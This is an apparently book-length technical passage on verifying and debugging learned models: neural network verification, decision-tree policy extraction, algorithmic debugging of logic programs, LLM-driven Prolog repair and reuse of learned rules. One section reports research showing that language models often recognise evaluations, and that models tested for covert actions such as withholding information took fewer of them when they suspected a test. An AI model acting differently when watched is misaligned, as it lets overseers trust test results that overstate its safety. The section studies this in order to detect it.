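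A set of rules can be harder to check than a decision diagram. To show that certain inputs guarantee a "yes", a tester must show that every combination of the remaining inputs satisfies at least one rule. If the rules have no variables but may test for the absence of a feature, this is coNP-complete, as it is for a multilayer network. If they also never test for absence, the tester only has to set the remaining inputs to false and see whether the rules still give "yes". The check is therefore easy because of particular restrictions on the rules, not because of their symbolic form alone.

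### Verifying neural networks

The most common unit in the networks these verification studies test is the ReLU, which passes on a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If a tester fixes which units are positive, the network becomes a linear function that standard methods can check, but with n units there can be as many as 2ⁿ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Its algorithm lets units temporarily break the ReLU rule while it searches for a solution, then repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into two cases only after five repairs have failed to settle it. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle all the others.

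"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" applied its solver to prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which 45 small networks of 300 ReLU units each could replace in under 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which can't rule out a fault between the simulated cases.

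Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" in two specified sets of situations with another aircraft directly ahead. They also proved for 41 networks that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, but ran out of time on four others. Those 41 proofs took 394,517 seconds in total, or about four and a half days. Their solver, Reluplex, answered each of eight simpler questions within 93 seconds, while none of five general-purpose solvers answered more than three of them within four hours.

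Tools have improved greatly since then. An annual competition gives them networks, properties to verify and time limits. In 2026, the organisers allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu questions, some of which had originally taken days. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. The runner-up, which the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote over two months, solved 3,108.

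These percentages apply to a chosen set of problems. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but the competition includes only 18 questions about it, some of which involve changing a single pixel. The vision transformers have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters because their proposers made them shallow and narrow enough to verify. Another benchmark concerns sentences put to chatbots, but it tests verification of only a small classifier. A separate language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the proof does not cover that step.

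Many of the questions concern robustness, meaning whether an image keeps its label when every pixel changes by at most a small amount. To build one benchmark, its proposer ran 60,000 such checks on six image classifiers whose training was meant to make them robust. After 1,000 seconds each, 2,994 checks (about 5%) were unfinished, and the share was 14% for the worst network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) calls neural network verification an open problem, as does the 2026 report.

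The verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues count one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Rounding makes some disagreements hard to settle, because a counterexample near the boundary may work in one implementation of the network and fail in another. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that others can check. A logic program can already provide a proof tree for each conclusion it derives, and anyone can recheck the clauses and facts in it.

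### Turning a neural policy into a tree

Another option is to train a neural network, copy its behaviour into a simpler model, and verify the copy. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) did this with VIPER, the method they introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. VIPER takes a trained neural policy, which chooses an action in each state of a game or control task, and produces a decision tree. Each path from the root to a leaf amounts to a non-recursive clause whose conditions are comparisons such as "the ball is left of this point".

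VIPER first runs the neural policy and records its actions. It trains a decision tree on this record, lets the tree play, and computes which action the neural policy would have taken in each state the tree reached. It adds these states and actions to the record and trains a new tree. The training data therefore includes situations that the tree's own mistakes lead to. For Atari Pong, VIPER ran 80 rounds of this process.

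VIPER also gives more weight to states in which a mistake is costly:

```
weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s,a) over all actions a
```

V(s) is the future reward from state s under the neural policy. Q(s,a) is the reward from taking action a and then following that policy. If every action leads to the same result, the weight is zero, and the tree does not need to copy the neural policy's choice. In Pong, this method produced a tree of 769 nodes with a perfect score, while an earlier imitation method needed 7,967 nodes.

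| Task | Property of the tree | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | how far the state can change before the action does, at five states | under 3 seconds per state |
| Toy version of Pong | never misses the ball (after a repair) | under 5 seconds |
| Cart-pole, moving right | pole stays up for the first ten steps | 1.5 seconds |
| Cart-pole, balancing | system settles at its goal from nearby states | 3.9 seconds |

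In the cart-pole task, a controller pushes a cart to keep a pole upright. Both cart-pole results rely on approximate equations for the motion.

For the Atari game, Bastani and colleagues ran Reluplex on a neural policy at the same five states. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of them and was still running after an hour on the fifth. The comparison is slightly indirect because they had to train a separate network. The network that VIPER had copied took images as input, whereas the tree used positions and velocities extracted from them.

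A toy version of Pong gives the best evidence for checking a learned controller's properties as well as its score. The decision tree that controlled the paddle had 31 nodes and played perfectly in tests. To prove that it never loses, Bastani and colleagues asked whether a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies again, so the game never ends. They encoded the tree and the ball's motion as linear conditions and gave them to a solver, which found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. They added a node to the tree to choose a safer action, reran the check and proved that the controller never loses.

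This counterexample did not affect the original network, so the copying may have introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues note that they could not tell whether the network had other counterexamples. The proof applies to the tree, so it protects a user only if the tree controls the paddle.

A tree that is easy to verify can still be hard to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a computer can always list the conditions behind a VIPER tree's action, but people cannot work through a deep tree. For half-cheetah, a simulated running task, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. Bastani and colleagues report no proof for that tree.

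### Models that recognise a test

Held-out testing relies on the model behaving in use as it did in the test, which is doubtful for language models that can tell the two apart. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish test transcripts from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

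A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, tested models for covert actions, such as deliberately withholding information from the user. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation. More of this awareness led to fewer covert actions, and less led to more. A good test result may therefore overstate how well such a model behaves elsewhere.

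In a self-contained set of rules, a difference of this kind would have to appear in a clause. For example:

```
connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,Y)
connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,Z), connected(Z,Y), under_test
```

This program finds every path when the fact under_test is present, but only single edges when it is absent. A computer can list every predicate the program uses, and a tester can delete under_test from the facts and see which conclusions disappear.

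The condition could have an uninformative name like `pred7`, or it could be a combination of ordinary facts that happens to be true only of the test data. A predicate that a neural network evaluates could also hide it. Rules can also behave differently in tests and in use without any special condition, as the two-edge program does if all the test graphs are small.

Exact verification of a neural network also deals with this problem for the inputs it covers, because a proof about every input in a region holds whether or not the network can detect a test there. It is hard to apply to large language models because they are far bigger than the transformers in the verification competition, and because nobody has precisely defined the region that contains all ordinary requests.

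### Proofs and the properties people choose

A good model can fail a test if the property being tested is wrong. One ACAS Xu property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 networks, but these later turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so they may continue to recommend a turn even when the other aircraft is far away.

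A model can also satisfy one property and lack another that matters. In the cart-pole balancing task, both the neural policy and the decision tree copied from it had perfect scores, meaning the pole never fell too far. But neither was stable, as a controller can keep the pole up without ever bringing the system to rest. Bastani and colleagues got a stable tree by copying a different controller, one designed for stability.

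The same thing can happen with the four-variable clause that fitted all six graph examples:

```
connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,Z), edge(W,Y)
```

The relation the clause defines is transitive on every graph. If X is connected to Y and Y to Z, then an edge leaves X and an edge enters Z, so the clause connects X to Z. A tester could prove transitivity for all graphs and still have the wrong program. On the original three nodes, the clause derives connected(b,b), although no path leads from b back to itself. That atom passes the transitivity check and is consistent with the six labelled examples. To catch the error, a tester would have to read the list of consequences or also check that no node is connected to itself in a graph without loops.

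## Finding and repairing a wrong rule

A failed test shows that a program is wrong, but it doesn't show which clause is at fault, and there may be hundreds. In 1982, Ehud Shapiro proposed algorithmic debugging, a method for finding the faulty clause. *A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging* (Caballero, Riesco and Silva, 2017) describes its two stages. The debugger first reruns the faulty computation and builds a tree of the intermediate results. It then asks an oracle, usually the user, whether particular results are right. The details depend on whether the program derived something false or failed to derive something true, because in the second case there is no proof to inspect.

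### Wrong answers

Suppose that nobody had supplied negative examples for the graph with edges from a to b and from b to c. The learner could then return this clause, which fits all three positive examples:

```
connected(X,Y) ← edge(Z,Y)
```

Suppose also that the background knowledge contains a rule for pairs of nodes with paths in both directions:

```
mutually_connected(X,Y) ← connected(X,Y), connected(Y,X)
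```

The program now derives mutually_connected(b,c), which is false because no path leads from c to b. This is the proof tree, with the oracle's judgements on the right:

```
mutually_connected(b,c)        false
    connected(b,c)             true
        edge(b,c)              (not asked)
    connected(c,b)             false
        edge(a,b)              true
```

The debugger knows that the root is false, so it asks about the root's children. The oracle accepts connected(b,c) and rejects connected(c,b). The debugger moves to connected(c,b) and asks about its only child, edge(a,b), which the oracle accepts. A false conclusion now rests on a true condition, so the debugger reports this instance of the learned clause:

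```
connected(c,b) ← edge(a,b)
```

The clause used an edge from a to b to prove something about c, because X appears in its head but not in its body. The rule for mutually_connected is not to blame, since one of its conditions was false. In general, if M is the intended interpretation, a clause instance is faulty when

```
H ← B₁, ..., Bₖ     with B₁, ..., Bₖ all in M, but H not in M
```

The proof of any wrong answer must contain such an instance. If you start at the root, which is false, and keep moving to a false child, you must eventually reach a false node with no false children, because the tree is finite. If that node is a supposed fact, the fact is wrong.

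Drabent (2023) points out in *On Feasibility of Declarative Diagnosis* that the user can answer the questions without looking at the program, because each question concerns only the truth of an atom. One wrong answer can still misdirect the search. If the oracle had accepted connected(c,b), the debugger would have found a false root with two true children and reported the rule for mutually_connected as wrong, although that rule is correct.

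Working down from the root can take many questions in a deep tree. Shapiro's "divide-and-query" strategy instead picks a node whose subtree holds about half of the remaining nodes. If the oracle accepts that node, the debugger discards the subtree, and otherwise it discards everything else. A proof with 1,000 steps then takes about ten questions if the tree divides evenly. Caballero and colleagues note that debuggers usually stop at the first fault they find, partly because several bad nodes may come from the same bug. The user repairs that fault, reruns the program and debugs again if another error appears.

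Finding the clause does not settle how to repair it. Either of these would stop the program from deriving connected(c,b):

```
connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,Y)
connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,Z), edge(Z,Y)
```

The single-edge clause alone fails to derive connected(a,c), and the two-edge clause alone fails to derive connected(a,b) and connected(b,c). A user who rechecks only the wrong answer that prompted the repair would not notice that the repair had also removed correct answers. Using both clauses gives the two-edge program from the earlier examples.

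Drabent argues that no method can consistently locate an error more precisely than to a whole clause. His earlier paper, *Correctness and completeness of logic programs* (2014), illustrates this with a buggy sorting program of Shapiro's that turns the list 2, 1, 3 into 2, 3, 1. The debugger traces the error to the insertion of 1 into the list containing only 3, which should give 1, 3 but gives 3, 1. The clause responsible inserts X into a list that starts with Y. It should step past Y when X is larger, but its condition is Y > X. One repair swaps X and Y in the comparison. Another swaps them in the clause's first and last atoms instead. Both edits produce the same rule, apart from variable names, so it makes little sense to ask which atom contained the mistake.

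### Missing answers

If an edge from c to d is added, the query connected(a,d) fails in the two-edge program, even though a path from a to d exists. The transitivity check had already revealed this gap, but not its cause.

Since no proof exists, the debugger examines the failed attempt to find one. It records each call the program made and all the answers that came back, then asks the oracle whether any answer is missing:

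| Call | Answers returned | Anything missing? |
|---|---|---|
| connected(a,d) | none | yes |
| edge(a,d) | none | no |
| edge(a,Z) | Z = b | no |
| edge(b,d) | none | no |

Every call below connected(a,d) returned everything it should have, so the fault must be in the definition of connected. None of its clauses can derive connected(a,d) from true conditions. The single-edge clause needs an edge from a to d, the two-edge clause needs a node with an edge from a and an edge to d, and the graph has neither.

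This diagnosis is less precise than the one for a wrong answer. It blames all the clauses for connected together, because nobody can tell whether one of them is too narrow or another clause is missing. The repair that works for paths of any length replaces the last condition of the two-edge clause:

```
before:  connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,Z), edge(Z,Y)
after:   connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,Z), connected(Z,Y)
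```

The program now derives connected(a,d). A user could also have got this answer by adding a clause for paths of three edges, or just the fact connected(a,d), but the program would then fail on a path of four edges. The debugger identifies a gap in the definition, but somebody still has to work out the general rule.

If the program had been recursive from the start but the fact edge(c,d) had been missing, the same query would have failed even though the learner's rules were correct. The debugger would have traced the missing answers from connected(a,d) to connected(b,d), then to connected(c,d) and edge(c,d), and prompted the user to add that fact.

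Negation can turn one kind of error into the other. Consider a rule that calls two nodes separate when the program cannot derive a connection between them:

```
separate(X,Y) ← node(X), node(Y), not connected(X,Y)
```

With the two-edge program, this rule derives the wrong answer separate(a,d) because connected(a,d) is missing. The debugger therefore has to switch methods partway through.

### What the oracle has to know

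Drabent suspects that algorithmic debugging was not widely adopted because the user must know exactly which atoms each predicate should make true. In the sorting example, the debugger may ask whether inserting 2 into the list 3, 1 should give 2, 3, 1. The insertion procedure is only meant for sorted lists, so there is no right answer. If the user rejects every such case, the repaired program has to check its input, which makes it slower. Drabent thinks this problem makes the method unusable in many practical cases, perhaps most.

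His solution uses two specifications, one listing the atoms the program must derive and a larger one listing those it may derive. The oracle consults the required list when diagnosing a missing answer, and rejects only atoms outside the permitted list when diagnosing a wrong one. In the graph example, the labels require three atoms and forbid three others. The user could leave connected(b,b) optional, and then neither its presence nor its absence would count as an error.

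Other researchers allow the oracle a third reply besides "correct" and "erroneous". *A three-valued semantics for logic programmers* describes debugging in which the oracle may call an atom "inadmissible", as it might for the unsorted list. Drabent objects to one such scheme because it treats these atoms the same way for both kinds of error. The standard algorithms need no change if there are two specifications.

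A learned program creates a further problem if the learner invented some of its predicates. Suppose that it had split the two-edge rule in two:

```
connected(X,Y) ← pred1(X,Y)
pred1(X,Y) ← edge(X,Z), edge(Z,Y)
```

Nobody can say whether `pred1(a,c)` should be true, because `pred1` has no intended meaning. Since its definition is not recursive, a computer can substitute the body of `pred1` into the first clause. The debugging questions are then only about `connected` and `edge`, which the user can answer, but the clauses may become very long. No finite expansion of a recursive invented predicate works for every graph, so someone has to work out what the predicate means before judging it.

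Programs with exceptions and constraints, such as those learned by ILASP, can have several equally good diagnoses. Shchekotykhin (2014), in *Interactive Debugging of ASP Programs*, observes that programmers often know what the output should be but not the intermediate atoms. His debugger compares the possible diagnoses and looks for a question to which they imply different answers. One strategy is to choose a question that would eliminate about half of the diagnoses whatever the answer. Another is to choose the question expected to provide the most information, given the programmer's estimates of which faults are likely.

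Drabent prefers showing the user the whole tree to having an algorithm choose the questions. The user can then answer the easy questions first, skip a hard one, or take back an answer. He bases this preference on his experience with prototypes, not on a trial with other users. Caballero and colleagues report that, despite many attempts to build mature tools, algorithmic debugging had not moved from academia into industry by 2017. That is a weak record for a technique that the argument for readable rules relies on, although it is better evidence that the technique is inconvenient than that it doesn't work.

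### Automatic repair and theory revision

Shapiro's *An Algorithm That Infers Theories from Facts* also uses the search for faults as a way of learning. It describes a learner that receives facts one at a time and follows the cycle of conjecture and refutation that later gave the Popper system its name. If the learner's rules entail something false, it traces the error and removes the clause responsible. If they miss something true, it adds more specific versions of clauses it had removed for being too general.

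Theory revision starts from an existing program, perhaps one written by an expert, and changes it to fit examples it gets wrong. The basic edits add or delete a clause, or a condition within a clause. The system scores the edited programs on the examples and keeps a good one. Revising the old program preserves whatever it got right, and the user can review a short list of changes instead of a new program.

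On the four-node graph, the two-edge program makes one error if the examples are the original six plus connected(a,d). Deleting the condition edge(Z,Y) gives a clause that connects any node with an outgoing edge to every node. The program now entails connected(a,d), but also all three negative examples, so errors rise to three. Adding the condition connected(Z,Y) would then complete the correct program and reduce errors to zero, but a system that accepts only changes that reduce errors would have rejected the deletion.

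The same two edits work better in reverse order. Adding connected(Z,Y) first doesn't change the program's results, because an edge from Z to Y already makes Z connected to Y. Deleting edge(Z,Y) then repairs the program. A system that accepts edits that leave the score unchanged can find this repair, but it may also spend a lot of time on edits that never lead to an improvement. Revision is quick when a small edit is enough to produce a good program, but it can get stuck when the original rules have the wrong structure.

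### How Popper uses failures

When a program fails, Popper uses the failure to rule out other programs rather than repairing the failed one. Morel and Cropper (2021), in *Learning Logic Programs by Explaining Failures*, extended Popper to look for a smaller part of the program that fails on its own. For a wrong answer, their version identifies the clauses used to prove it. For a missing answer, it can also identify conditions within a clause.

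Suppose that the learner tries this clause on the original three-node graph:

```
connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,X), edge(X,Y)
```

For the positive example connected(a,b), Prolog looks for an edge from a to itself, finds none and stops. It never reaches edge(X,Y), so the failure cannot depend on that condition. The learner can then blame this smaller clause:

```
connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,X)
```

The system can exclude every program whose clauses all contain edge(X,X), whatever their other conditions. When an answer is missing, it tests the fragment again before excluding anything, because removing conditions or clauses can change what the rest of the program derives. It can skip this test for wrong answers, because the fragment still contains a complete proof of the wrong answer.

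Morel and Cropper compared the two versions on a task in which a robot has to move right along a corridor. To find a solution with five moves, the original Popper generated 1,300 programs and the extended version generated 62. With ten moves, the extended version generated 1,404 programs from a space of 1.4 million and took about 80 seconds. The original exceeded its ten-minute limit at six moves. This task suits the method very well, because a plan that starts with a wrong move cannot succeed, whatever moves follow.

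The results on ten list-processing problems were mixed:

| Problem | Programs, original | Programs, extended | Seconds, original | Seconds, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a list | 590 | 60 | 16 | 1 |
| Find a duplicate | 1,223 | 644 | 53 | 20 |
| Last element | 232 | 64 | 3 | 2 |
| Even numbers only | 306 | 278 | 7 | 7 |
| Sorted or not | 708 | 599 | 29 | 31 |

The extended version generated fewer programs on all ten problems but was slightly slower on three, including the test for sorted lists, because finding the explanations also takes time. The two versions were almost equally accurate, so the benefit was speed.

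The explanations could also be more precise. One failed candidate required the same number to be both odd and even. The system traced the failure to a fragment containing both conditions, but the fragment also included the condition that the number came from the input list. Morel and Cropper note that the system should ideally learn that a number can never be both odd and even.

This use of debugging avoids the intended-interpretation problem because the labelled examples are its only oracle, so it needs no judgements about intermediate steps. For the same reason, it can't detect errors that the examples don't reveal, such as the two-edge program's failure on longer paths.

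### A language model as the oracle

A language model can answer a debugger's questions much faster than a person. *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (Qiu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes ABPR, a system in which a language model writes a Prolog program, inspects a record of its derivation and repairs the program. A separate Prolog program produces the record by running the candidate and noting each goal, its inputs and outputs, and its subgoals. The record therefore shows what the candidate did, rather than the model's account of it.

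The main test was ARC-AGI-2, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives two to five pairs of input and output grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ABPR ran eight attempts in parallel, each with up to nine rounds of repair, and chose two final programs by a vote that favoured diversity. A puzzle counted as solved if either program was right. With execution feedback, the model received wrong outputs and error messages. In the full system, it also received proof trees and instructions for using them to locate the fault.

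| Model | First attempt | Execution feedback | Proof trees as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 34.03% | 49.17% | 56.67% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 31.11% | 43.33% | 53.33% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 8.33% | not reported | 30.00% |
| GPT-5.5, xHigh | 85.00% | not reported | 98.33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.75% | not reported | 5.00% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.83% | not reported | 2.50% |

For the two Gemini models, the proof trees added 7.5 and 10 percentage points, or nine and twelve of the 120 puzzles. This is probably not chance, since the full system's score varied by only about one point between repeated runs. But execution feedback alone accounts for about two-thirds of Gemini-3-Flash's total gain and 55% of Gemini-3-Pro's, so Qiu and colleagues' own figures don't support their claim that the gains come primarily from the proof trees. GPT-5.5 rose to 98.33%, but without a run using only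 execution feedback we can't tell how much of that rise came from the trees.

Qiu and colleagues also used two sets of matrix puzzles in which the solver must infer a missing entry from symbolic facts. There they had the language model Qwen3-Coder write the Prolog programs, and they compared these with programs in Python:

| Method | I-RAVEN-X | A-I-RAVEN-style |
|---|---|---|
| Prolog, first attempt | 34.00% | 28.20% |
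| Prolog, execution feedback | 39.60% | 34.00% |
| Prolog, proof trees as well | 88.60% | 93.60% |
| Python, first attempt | 64.00% | 74.00% |
| Python, execution feedback | 81.60% | 88.60% |

The 49-point gain from proof trees on I-RAVEN-X is the most striking result, but the Python figures make it harder to interpret. The Python programs scored much higher from the start, and ordinary feedback raised their score to 81.60%. The gap between the two best methods is 7 points on I-RAVEN-X and 5 on the other set. If Qwen3-Coder also wrote the Python, part of the 49 points may come from helping it with a language it writes badly.

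In the experiment, the model never receives a similar trace of a Python program, so the results can't separate the benefit of logic from the benefit of seeing intermediate results. In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues work through the same reachability error as in the missing-answer example above, in both Python and Prolog. A Python debugger shows that the search reached node b and that the check for an edge from b to d failed. The Prolog trace shows the same failed check. In either language, the reader has to realise that the function should call itself, and can repair it by changing one call. Caballero and colleagues describe algorithmic debuggers for several other kinds of language, including object-oriented ones, so algorithmic debugging is not limited to logic programs.

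Using a language model as the oracle weakens the method's guarantee. Shapiro showed that the search ends at a faulty clause if every answer is correct. The language model does not know the intended rule, since working it out is the task. It guesses from the example grids which intermediate results are wrong, and then writes the repair itself. Qiu and colleagues justify this by citing evidence that checking a step is easier for models than producing a whole solution. Running the repaired program on the example grids catches many bad guesses, but a program that fits every example can still apply the wrong rule to the new grid.

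The method also depends on a good first program. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired its own programs, its score rose from 3.75% to 5.00%. When it repaired programs that Gemini-3-Pro had written, the score rose from 27.92% to 42.92%. Claude did the repairs in both cases, so most of the difference must come from the starting programs. A proof tree can help correct a condition in a roughly suitable program, but it is much less useful if the program is about the wrong objects.

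### Repairing a neural network

A neural network has no clause for a debugger to report. A developer who finds a wrong answer can edit some of the weights directly or train the network further on corrected examples. The small network from the first worked example is enough to show how each of these can go wrong. It adds one weight for the first node in a pair to one for the second, and a positive total means "connected":

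| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First node | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Second node | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose somebody removes the edge from b to c. In the logic program, deleting the fact edge(b,c) also removes connected(b,c) and connected(a,c), because the program derived both from it. In the network, a developer could lower b's weight as a first node from 0 to −1.5. The pair (b,c) then correctly scores −0.5, but the other five answers stay the same, including the one for (a,c), which still scores 2 although no path now leads from a to c.

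A good edit must update the answers that depend on the changed fact and leave unrelated answers alone. This also applies to language models, where editing methods alter selected weights so that the model gives a new answer to a factual question. If a developer changes the name of a country's president, the model should also change its answer about who is married to the president, but not its answers about other countries. A logic program that stores the president's name once and derives the dependent answers from it would update them automatically. If it stored the spouse as a separate fact, the edit could leave that fact out of date, as can happen in a language model.

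Further training can have the opposite side effect. Suppose the users of the original graph decide that "connected" should mean a direct edge, so the answer for (a,c) must become "no". They can fix the two-edge program by deleting the two-edge clause. In the network, training on the corrected pair alone would lower the two weights that pair uses, a's as a first node and c's as a second node. If both fall from 1 to −0.25, (a,c) scores −0.5, but (a,b) and (b,c) now score −0.25 each, so the repair breaks two correct answers.

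The usual remedy is to include the other examples in the training. These weights get all six pairs right:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First node | −0.5 | 1 | −2 |
| Second node | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |

The network now scores (b,b) at 2 and so reports that b is connected to itself, which it did not do before. No choice of weights avoids this, because in a network of this form

```
score(a,b) + score(b,c) = score(a,c) + score(b,b)
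```

If both scores on the left are positive and score(a,c) is negative, score(b,b) must be positive. Training kept the six labelled answers correct, but the side effect appeared in a pair that nobody had labelled. A larger network could avoid this error, but its developer would still have to test for side effects elsewhere.

Retraining has one clear advantage over algorithmic debugging. It needs only correct final answers, so nobody has to judge the intermediate steps or understand the fault. This suits it to tasks such as recognising faces, where people know the right answer but couldn't write the rule.

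### How far a changed clause reaches

Editing a clause is local in the text of a program, but not necessarily in its conclusions. Suppose that somebody had noticed that the two-edge program finds only nearby nodes and had used it to define a new predicate:

```
near(X,Y) ← connected(X,Y)
```

Making `connected` recursive repairs it correctly, but also makes `near(a,d)` true even though `d` is three edges away, because the rule for `near` relied on the bug. The repair also changes the results of any later learning tasks that use `connected` as background knowledge.

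Shchekotykhin describes a similar risk for answer set programs. A programmer may remove or weaken a constraint to allow one solution that it wrongly excluded, without foreseeing all the other solutions the change will allow.

Because the rules are written out, a computer can list the predicates that a repair might affect. It starts with the edited predicate, adds every predicate whose clauses use it, and repeats this for each predicate added. In the example, a change to connected can affect near, separate and mutually_connected, but not edge or any other predicate outside the list. If none of the affected clauses contains "not", making connected more general can only add conclusions. If some do, it can also remove conclusions, as the recursive repair removes separate(a,d).

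This guarantee is most useful when a program's parts are fairly independent. If nearly every predicate depends on `connected`, the list covers nearly the whole program and the user has to retest all of it. Bastani and colleagues added only one node to repair the tree that played toy Pong, but they reran the proof for the whole controller before accepting the change.

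## Reusing learned rules as background knowledge

In the definition of the learning problem, the background knowledge B and the hypothesis H appear together, as the set B ∪ H. Both are sets of clauses, and forward chaining treats every clause alike, whether a person wrote it or a program learned it. After finishing one task, a user can therefore set up the next one with

```
new background knowledge = B ∪ H
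```

The learned clauses H can be added to the background knowledge B without translation or retraining. If H defines only predicates that no clause in B mentions, adding it also leaves all of B's earlier conclusions unchanged.

Suppose that a user adopts the correct recursive program for `connected` and next wants to learn which nodes lie on a cycle, meaning that a path leads from the node back to itself. One clause is enough:

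```
in_cycle(X) ← connected(X,X)
```

Without `connected`, the learner would have only `edge` to work with and would have to invent the missing relation:

```
in_cycle(X) ← pred1(X,X)
pred1(X,Y) ← edge(X,Y)
pred1(X,Y) ← edge(X,Z), pred1(Z,Y)
```

Both versions give the same answers about cycles, but the second has three clauses instead of one. It is also harder to learn, because the examples label only nodes on cycles and include no labels for when `pred1` should hold.

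### Inherited errors and repairs

If the user had adopted the two-edge program instead, the clause for `in_cycle` would miss all three nodes in a loop from a to b to c and back to a. That program connects each node to the other two but not to itself, because the path back has three edges. The clause itself is correct, and it would still find cycles of one or two edges, so a test on graphs with only such cycles would not reveal the problem.

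The earlier repair to `connected`, which made the second clause recursive, also corrects `in_cycle`. The program can now derive connected(b,a), combine it with edge(a,b) to derive connected(a,a), and conclude in_cycle(a). Nobody has to relearn `in_cycle` or collect new examples of cycles. If fifty later definitions used `connected`, the one edit would apply to all of them.

An error can also be in a part of the relation that the first task never used. The four-variable clause from the earlier sections wrongly derives connected(b,b) on the straight line from a to b to c, so `in_cycle` would report a cycle in a graph that has none. The same problem can arise without a mistake. A user who plans routes might reasonably decide that every node is connected to itself, but anyone who reused that definition to find cycles would find one at every node.

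A learner can sometimes work around a faulty definition. If the library contains the two-edge program and the examples of `in_cycle` include a three-node loop, the learner might return this clause:

```
in_cycle(X) ← edge(X,Y), connected(Y,X)
```

It finds cycles of up to three edges. After a user repairs `connected`, it finds cycles of every length, so the workaround is harmless but longer than necessary. The same repair broke the rule for `near` in the previous section, so the user still has to recheck every definition built on a repaired predicate.

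### From Marvin to Playgol

Before ILP had a name, programs already reused concepts they had learned. In 1986, Claude Sammut and Ranan Banerji described Marvin, which learned concepts by asking a trainer questions and stored them to use in describing later ones.

Such a learner has to decide which tasks to attempt first. In *Bias reformulation for one-shot function induction*, Lin, Dechter and colleagues (2014) used a method called dependent learning, which finds an order automatically. The learner first tries to solve every task with a single clause, then tries the remaining tasks with up to two clauses, then three, and so on. At each stage, it adds its solutions and any predicates it invented to its background knowledge. On 17 string transformation tasks, this worked substantially better than learning each program separately. The learner often reused its earlier programs, forming a library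 in which complex programs were built from simpler ones.

Dependent learning needs a set of tasks from the user, including some easy ones. *Playgol* (Cropper, 2019) also generates its own tasks at random, tries to solve them with Metagol, and saves any programs it finds. It starts on the user's tasks after this "play" stage.

In one experiment, a robot had to get itself and a ball from one arrangement to another on a grid. Without play, the learner solved 12% of 1,000 tasks on a 5 × 5 grid. After 1,000 play tasks, it solved almost all of them. On a 6 × 6 grid, 1,200 play tasks raised the figure from 7% to more than 60%. The learner is unlikely to have improved simply by meeting the user's tasks during play, since Cropper estimates that drawing all of them by chance would take about 5 million play tasks on the smaller grid and 24 million on the larger.

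The gain was smaller on 94 real string tasks, such as turning "22 July,1983 (35 years old)" into "JUL". Accuracy on held-out examples rose from 25% without play to almost 37% after 2,000 play tasks, and it stopped improving along the way, perhaps because many play tasks were irrelevant. The program for the month task begins with this clause:

```
build_95(A,B) ← play_228(A,C), play_136_1(C,B)
```

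The first condition skips to the first capital letter and copies it. The second writes the next two letters as capitals. Playgol learned both during play on random strings of letters and symbols. The program and the definitions it relies on have six clauses in total, one more than the learner would try for a single task. A version of Playgol that saved its solutions but not its invented predicates did worse. It could not have found this program, which uses the invented predicate `play_136_1`, a name that gives little idea of what the predicate does.

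Each play task has only one example, so any program that maps that input to that output counts as a solution. Nobody checks what these programs do on other inputs before they enter the library. This did little damage here because the learner still tests each final program on the user's examples and can ignore any play program that doesn't help.

### What an extra predicate costs

Each predicate in the library is another symbol that the learner can try in every position of every clause. For Metagol, which builds clauses from metarules (fixed clause shapes), the number of possible programs is at most

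```
(m × p^(j+1))^n
```

where m is the number of metarules, j is the largest number of conditions in a metarule's body, p is the number of available predicate symbols and n is the number of clauses in the program. To build one clause, the learner picks one of the m metarules and puts one of p symbols in each of its positions. There is one position in the head and there are up to j in the body, which gives at most m × p^(j+1) clauses. Choosing n clauses raises this number to the power n. The true number is lower, because this calculation counts the same clauses in a different order as a new program.

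For one metarule with two conditions, three predicates, and a target program of three clauses, the bound is (3³)³ = 19,683 programs. If the learner adds a fourth predicate that replaces two of the three clauses, much as `connected` did for `in_cycle`, the bound falls to 4³ = 64. If the new predicate is useless, the target still has three clauses and the bound rises to (4³)³ = 262,144.

A larger space also requires more examples, because more wrong programs can fit the data by luck. According to a result that Cropper uses, the number of examples s is sufficient if

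```
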